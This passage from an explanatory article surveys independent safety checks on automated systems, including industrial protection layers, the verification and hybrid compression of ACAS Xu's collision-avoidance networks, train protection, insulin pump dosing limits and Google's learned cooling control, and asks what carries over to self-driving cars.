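because a fault has been present for half the interval, on average, when a test reveals it. With one hidden fault every 50 years and a yearly test, the switch fails about once in 100 demands. With a monthly test it fails about once in 1,200. HSE therefore tells its inspectors to look for periodic testing, and for control over who can change the software.

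At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, both layers of protection against overfilling failed in December 2005. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck, as it had 14 times in just over three months. The independent switch didn't work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, the vapour exploded and more than 40 people were hurt. The gauge and the switch had separate hardware, but the same organisation maintained both badly.

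Network connections can also weaken the separation. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to install their own code. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

HSE recommends backing up electronic protection with different technology, such as a relief valve, which opens under pressure without software or power. It also recommends separate utilities and test procedures. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* requires each major-hazard site to show a direct link between a safety system and the hazard it protects against.

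### How ACAS Xu's tables became networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second it issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in advance, for a grid of situations defined by distance, angles, speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

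ACAS Xu has five lookup tables, each covering nearly 90 million situations and taking up 944 MB (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). A recent flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory in total (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables. The networks take up about 3 MB (*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020).

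Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, point by point. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was a turn. An average can hide this weakness. If nine in ten situations need no turn, a network that scores 98% on those and 57% on the rest still averages 94%. Some of the mismatches are harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, so the figures do not give a collision rate.

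### What verification found

Researchers first proved individual properties of some networks, for example that a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof covers one decision, so it doesn't show that a series of turns avoids a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the series, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded each situation to a grid, divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the system's own advisories could lead to a near-collision from a safe distance. They found examples within a minute and replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind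 it, and the system turned it back into that path.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only one in about every 14 batches when the altitude gap was closing. They did prove a rounded version of the system safe under narrower conditions. One proof covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour), and another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder.

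A sister system gives climb and descend advisories. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked its networks against a proven set of safe manoeuvres, for intruders in level flight. They examined how the networks behaved after each of eight previous advisories. After two of these, they proved the networks safe with no time limit. After each of the other six, they found thousands of unsafe regions. In one example, the advisory changed from climb to descend, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

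The tables may also have faults. Boniol and colleagues tested them against ten properties that earlier researchers had written for the networks, and four of the properties failed on at least one table. Either the tables are wrong in those places or the properties are, and a network that copied the tables perfectly would not show which.

### Keeping the table where the network fails

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the table and the network. They divided the situations into 304,000 boxes. For each box, verification software calculated every advisory the network could give and checked whether the table could give the same ones. Where the software couldn't confirm this, they stored that part of the original table. In flight, a small module checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does,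 the drone uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

The two designs used 122 MB and 218 MB of networks, which agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The stored pieces of table took only 162 kB and 39 kB. But the study covered only two aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, so it gives little indication of how much of the table the full system would need to store.

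Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each wrong answer. The vertical networks were right at 97.77% of points, but the corrections took up 99.4% of the hybrid's memory. The hybrids are guaranteed to give the right answer only at the grid points, and the system rounds every real situation to the nearest one.

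| Design | What it covers | Networks | Stored table | Network agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | Full horizontal system | None | 4.7 GB | – |
| Damour and colleagues, narrower networks | One altitude, fixed speeds | 122 MB | 162 kB | 95.4% |
| Damour and colleagues, wider networks | One altitude, fixed speeds | 218 MB | 39 kB | 95.8% |
| Christensen and colleagues, horizontal | Simplified system | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 99.65% |
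| Christensen and colleagues, vertical | Simplified system | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 97.77% |

Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with the 4 GiB that the real system needs. A fairer comparison is with the simplified tables, which have about 2.2 million grid points for the horizontal system and 36.5 million for the vertical one. Storing a one-byte advisory for each point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, in each case less than the corresponding hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical hybrid to about 20 MiB, and they present their work as a demonstration of the method.

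Boniol and colleagues converted each full table into a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The five diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB together, and give exactly the advisories in the tables. They leave out the scores behind each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders, so they handle only one. For a single intruder, the learned model has no obvious advantage over the diagrams.

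### Aviation's rules for learned components

The hybrid's designers decide before take-off where the network may act, while run-time assurance makes that decision in flight. The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for run-time assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The practice follows the Simplex pattern, with one or more recovery functions, and adds a component that manages the data the monitor receives.

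The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. Its current guidance, Issue 02 of a Concept Paper from March 2024, covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. It includes a chapter on reducing the risk that remains after an applicant has tested the learned part, and one of its objectives is a measurable bound on errors with new inputs. Christensen and colleagues point out that statistical bounds are usually too loose for large networks, and that a hybrid checked at every grid point avoids this problem.

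In June 2026 EASA (2026) proposed an Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August. The agency had separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

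A September paper by EASA (2026) for Asian and Pacific regulators extends the reasoning about checks to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such checks, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

### Automatic trains under supervision

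On an automatic railway, one system drives and another supervises. Automatic train operation accelerates, coasts and stops at platforms. Automatic train protection calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop within the distance it is allowed to travel. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,400 metres to stop. If the driving system, or a human driver, brakes too late, the protection system applies the brakes.

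Trains have run automatically on London's Victoria line since 1968 and on the Thameslink route through central London since 2018. On Thameslink, the European Train Control System supervises the automatic driving. Engineers develop this protection system to the strictest integrity level and can hold the driving software to a much lower one. Pairing a learned driver with a checker is meant to achieve the same division.

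Train protection works because it needs only a few numbers: position, speed, gradient, braking ability and the end of the permitted track. It relies on signalling equipment to detect other trains, and fails when that detection fails. In Washington in June 2009, a track circuit failed to register a stationary metro train. The control system treated the track as clear and sent the train behind a speed command of 55 miles per hour. The operator of the moving train braked when she saw the train ahead, but she and eight passengers died.

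Train protection also can't detect a person or a lorry on the line. Railways deal with this mainly by keeping people off the track, with fences, tunnels and platform doors. Learned models have entered the field to detect such obstacles. In Germany, the safe.trAIn project set out in 2022 to build a safety case for AI that detects obstacles in front of driverless regional trains, which involves the same difficulties as building one for a car's perception software.

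### Dosing limits on insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a pump that adjusts their insulin every few minutes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a controller calculates the dose. Too much insulin can kill within hours, so manufacturers limit what the controller can do.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, adjusts its settings based on the user's recent insulin needs but can't exceed a maximum delivery rate. If the controller stays at that maximum or at its minimum for several hours, or if its checks flag the sensor readings as unreliable, the pump switches to a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. It then returns to manual settings.

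Suppose a faulty glucose sensor reads far too high and the controller calculates an insulin rate of 6 units an hour. With a cap of 2 units an hour, the user gets 1 unit in half an hour instead of 3. If each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, someone who started at 6 ends at 3.5, which is low but treatable. Without the cap, the 3 units would be enough to cause a life-threatening drop.

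In the 670G's main trial, 124 people used the system for 12,389 days with no severe low-glucose episode. That is about 34 years of use, so the true rate could still have been as high as one episode every 11 years, and the trial had no comparison group. A later trial of Tandem's Control-IQ system had a comparison group and followed 168 people for six months. Those with automated dosing spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, against 59% for the others, and neither group had a severe low-glucose episode. Both trials tested whole systems, so they don't show how much the limits contributed.

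Fallbacks that interrupt too often can also drive people back to a less effective method. In one group of 92 young people who started on the 670G, about 30% had stopped using its automatic mode within six months, and they complained of alarms and the work of calibrating the sensor.

Recalls show that dosing limits don't protect against every device fault. In 2020 Medtronic recalled about 322,000 insulin pumps, including the 670G, because a broken or missing ring could let the insulin cartridge move. The pump could then deliver the wrong amount even if its software respected every limit. Medtronic had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about 3 million of its glucose sensors might read too low, and reported 736 serious incidents and seven deaths that might be connected. An automated pump using such a sensor would withhold insulin, which a maximum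 dose can't prevent.

### Google's cooling system

In 2018, Google let a learned system directly control the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the most efficient ones within limits the operators had set. Local software checked each instruction against the same limits before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI left its permitted range, control passed to the older rule-based system. Google reported energy savings that grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

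Later systems have followed the same pattern. In 2022 Google's researchers reported energy savings of 9% and 13% from learned control in two commercial buildings. In 2024 Meta reported that a controller trained in simulation cut fan energy by 20% in a pilot at one of its data-centre regions. Both results concern efficiency. A server room warms up over minutes, which gives the older system time to take over, and an error usually damages equipment rather than injuring people.

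### What carries over to the road

Some of these practices would work on cars now. Firms could regularly test a checker by feeding it recorded hazards, as plants test their level switches, and publish a list that links each check to the hazard it addresses. They could also have separate teams maintain the checker and train the driver. Several of a car's limits are as measurable as a train's, since radar gives the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and a map gives the speed limit.

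A bigger difference is how often the protection has to act. IEC 61511 treats a safety system as low-demand if the plant needs it no more than once a year. If a learned driver makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours and its robotaxi is on the road for 6,000 hours a year, it would need its checker six times a year. Most faults in the checker would then matter before a yearly test found them, so the checker must test itself continuously.

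The ACAS Xu method transfers least well. Its designers could check a network against a table because the system takes only seven numbers as input and the grid is finite. A single 5-megapixel colour image holds 120 million bits, so the number of possible images has about 36 million digits, and nobody has a table of right answers for them. A car maker could use the hybrid for a function that takes only distances and speeds, such as following the car in front, but the distances would still come from a perception system that nobody has proved correct.

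Systems also differ in whether they can stop safely. A train that stops on a protected line is normally safe because the signals hold the next train back, but a car that stops on a motorway has no such protection. An insulin pump can't just stop either, because its user will fall ill without insulin, so its makers had to design a reduced mode that is safe for a limited time.

Firms can get conditions closer to a railway's by choosing where they operate. On a fenced busway, for example, stopping is usually safe.
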